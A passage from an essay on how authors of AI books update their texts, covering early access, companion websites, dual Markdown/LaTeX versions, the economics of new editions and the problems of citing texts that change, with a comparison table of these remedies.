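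Early access lets people read a book sooner, but it doesn't update copies already in print. Lambert complained in the letter that even basic definitions of common training algorithms were hard to find in public. In a field like that, getting a chapter a year early may be more useful than getting a perfect one. Early readers also find mistakes while the author can still fix them. But they may learn from a chapter the author later rewrites, as Lambert did with his chapter on reasoning, and never read the new version. The finished book's front matter directs readers to a discussion forum and other online resources, which can collect corrections but can't change the printed text.

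The main difficulty was keeping two versions consistent. Lambert had the website in Markdown, a simple format for web pages, and the publisher's version in LaTeX, a typesetting language common in mathematics. Readers sent him comments on the website while Manning's editors worked on a separate copy of the LaTeX version. Any change to one version had to go into the other in a different format, without undoing the editors' work.

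In his Interconnects post about writing the book, he estimated that this work took tens of hours with the help of AI agents and would easily have taken five times as long without them. If "tens of hours" means 20 to 50, the copying alone would have taken 100 to 250 hours, or about two and a half to six working weeks. He also used AI for the editors' queries during his second review of the full manuscript. Claude Code went through the file, showed him each query with the surrounding text, and classified it as an apparent typo or something more difficult. He found this efficient.

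A less technical author, or one writing in 2022, would probably have let one of the versions fall behind. Once the book is printed, only the website can be updated. If Lambert keeps updating it, the site will gradually become a draft of the second edition, and buyers of the paperback will have the older text.

### What a new edition costs

A new edition is the only one of these remedies that lets an author remove material from a printed book. The author can delete obsolete sections, shorten chapters that got too much space, move topics from the back to the front, and change the title if the publisher agrees.

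Bernoff estimates that an updated edition takes a quarter to a half as much work as the original. The author keeps the main idea and structure, replaces what has changed, and cuts sections on products that no longer exist. He recommends doing this every year for books about technology. By his estimate, four annual updates would take as much work as one to two new books. Yudkowsky and Soares had been working for about 14 months when they announced their book, so each update would have taken them about three and a half to seven months.

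The estimate is an editor's rule of thumb for business books, and the editor would get some of that work. It also assumes that the book keeps its structure. Lambert beat the estimate in one respect, since his December 2025 update took about a month and the first complete version took eleven. But he had been revising all year, and the month didn't include Manning's editing and production. An author returning to a 2022 book on post-training might need much more than half the original time, because RLVR changed which chapters the book should have.

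Bernoff's example of regular updating is David Meerman Scott's *The New Rules of Marketing and PR*, which reached its ninth edition 17 years after the first appeared in 2007. A new edition about every two years is impressive but far from annual. Scott publishes with Wiley, a traditional publisher, and Bernoff thinks the first edition's good sales helped a good deal.

Sales matter because the publisher has to pay for editing, typesetting and indexing again and may have to write off unsold copies of the old edition. The new edition has to recover this money through extra sales, meaning copies the old edition would not have sold. If a revision costs £15,000 and each copy brings in £5 after printing and the bookshop's share, the new edition has to sell 3,000 extra copies to break even. These figures are invented, but they show why a press like Collective Ink, with its very small first printings,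 will rarely revise a book.

Textbooks are more likely to be revised, because new students arrive every year and a new edition makes second-hand copies less attractive. This helps the publisher but costs students more. Few readers of a trade book would see a new edition, so an afterword in the paperback is a reasonable compromise.

But strong sales don't guarantee frequent revision. According to Russell's biographical note in *Human Compatible*, more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries use *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its first edition came out in 1995 and its fourth in 2020, an average gap of more than eight years. Revising a book of over a thousand pages is a lot of work even if it takes a quarter of the effort of writing it, and lecturers who have built courses around one edition may not be eager for the next.

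### Citing a text that changes

The most thorough ways of updating a book also make it harder to cite. Russell added the new material in the 2023 reissue of *Human Compatible* at the back, so page references to the original should still lead to the same words. A new edition changes the page numbers, but readers can use the edition number on the cover to identify the text a scholar cited.

A website may have no such number, so two people who cite the same address a year apart may be describing different arguments. Carlsmith's report had this problem on a small scale, because he raised his estimate in a note added later to the online abstract. He avoided most of the confusion by dating the note and leaving the original figure in place.

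Lambert's changelog serves the same purpose for a whole book, though it lists the main changes without preserving the earlier wording. His April 2025 version survives as a separate dated document, which is better for checking exactly what he wrote. The suggested citation on Hendrycks's website gives the year as 2024, but the printed book's copyright page has 2025, so a reader who sees both in a bibliography could reasonably take them for two editions.

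Bernoff points out that authors who self-publish can "sneak small updates" into an ebook or a print-on-demand book. This works well for a wrong date or a broken link, since later buyers get the corrected text at almost no cost. For larger changes it is the worst option for citation, because two copies with the same cover and edition number would differ without either owner knowing. An author who makes such changes should at least print a revision date on the copyright page.

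The table shows what each remedy can do about the four ways in which a passage dates. It applies only to readers who see the remedy, and for a companion website these may be a small minority.

| Remedy | Refuted | Replaced | Missing | Out of proportion | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afterword or added chapter | Author can admit the error, but the passage stays | Author can describe the new method, but the old one stays | Works well until the addition dates | Little help unless very long | *Human Compatible* (2023 reissue), *Tänkande maskiner* |
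| Companion website | Works if someone keeps it up | Works if someone keeps it up | Works well, with unlimited space | No change to the printed book | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *From Tool to Actor* |
| Early access | Only before text lock | Only before text lock | Only before text lock | Only before text lock | *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
| Full text online | Author can correct the passage | Author can rewrite the section | Author can add a chapter | Author can rebalance the web version, not the printed one | *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*; *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (no changelog on its main page) |
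| New edition | Fixed for new buyers | Fixed for new buyers | Fixed for new buyers | Fixed for new buyers, if the author is willing to cut | *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* |
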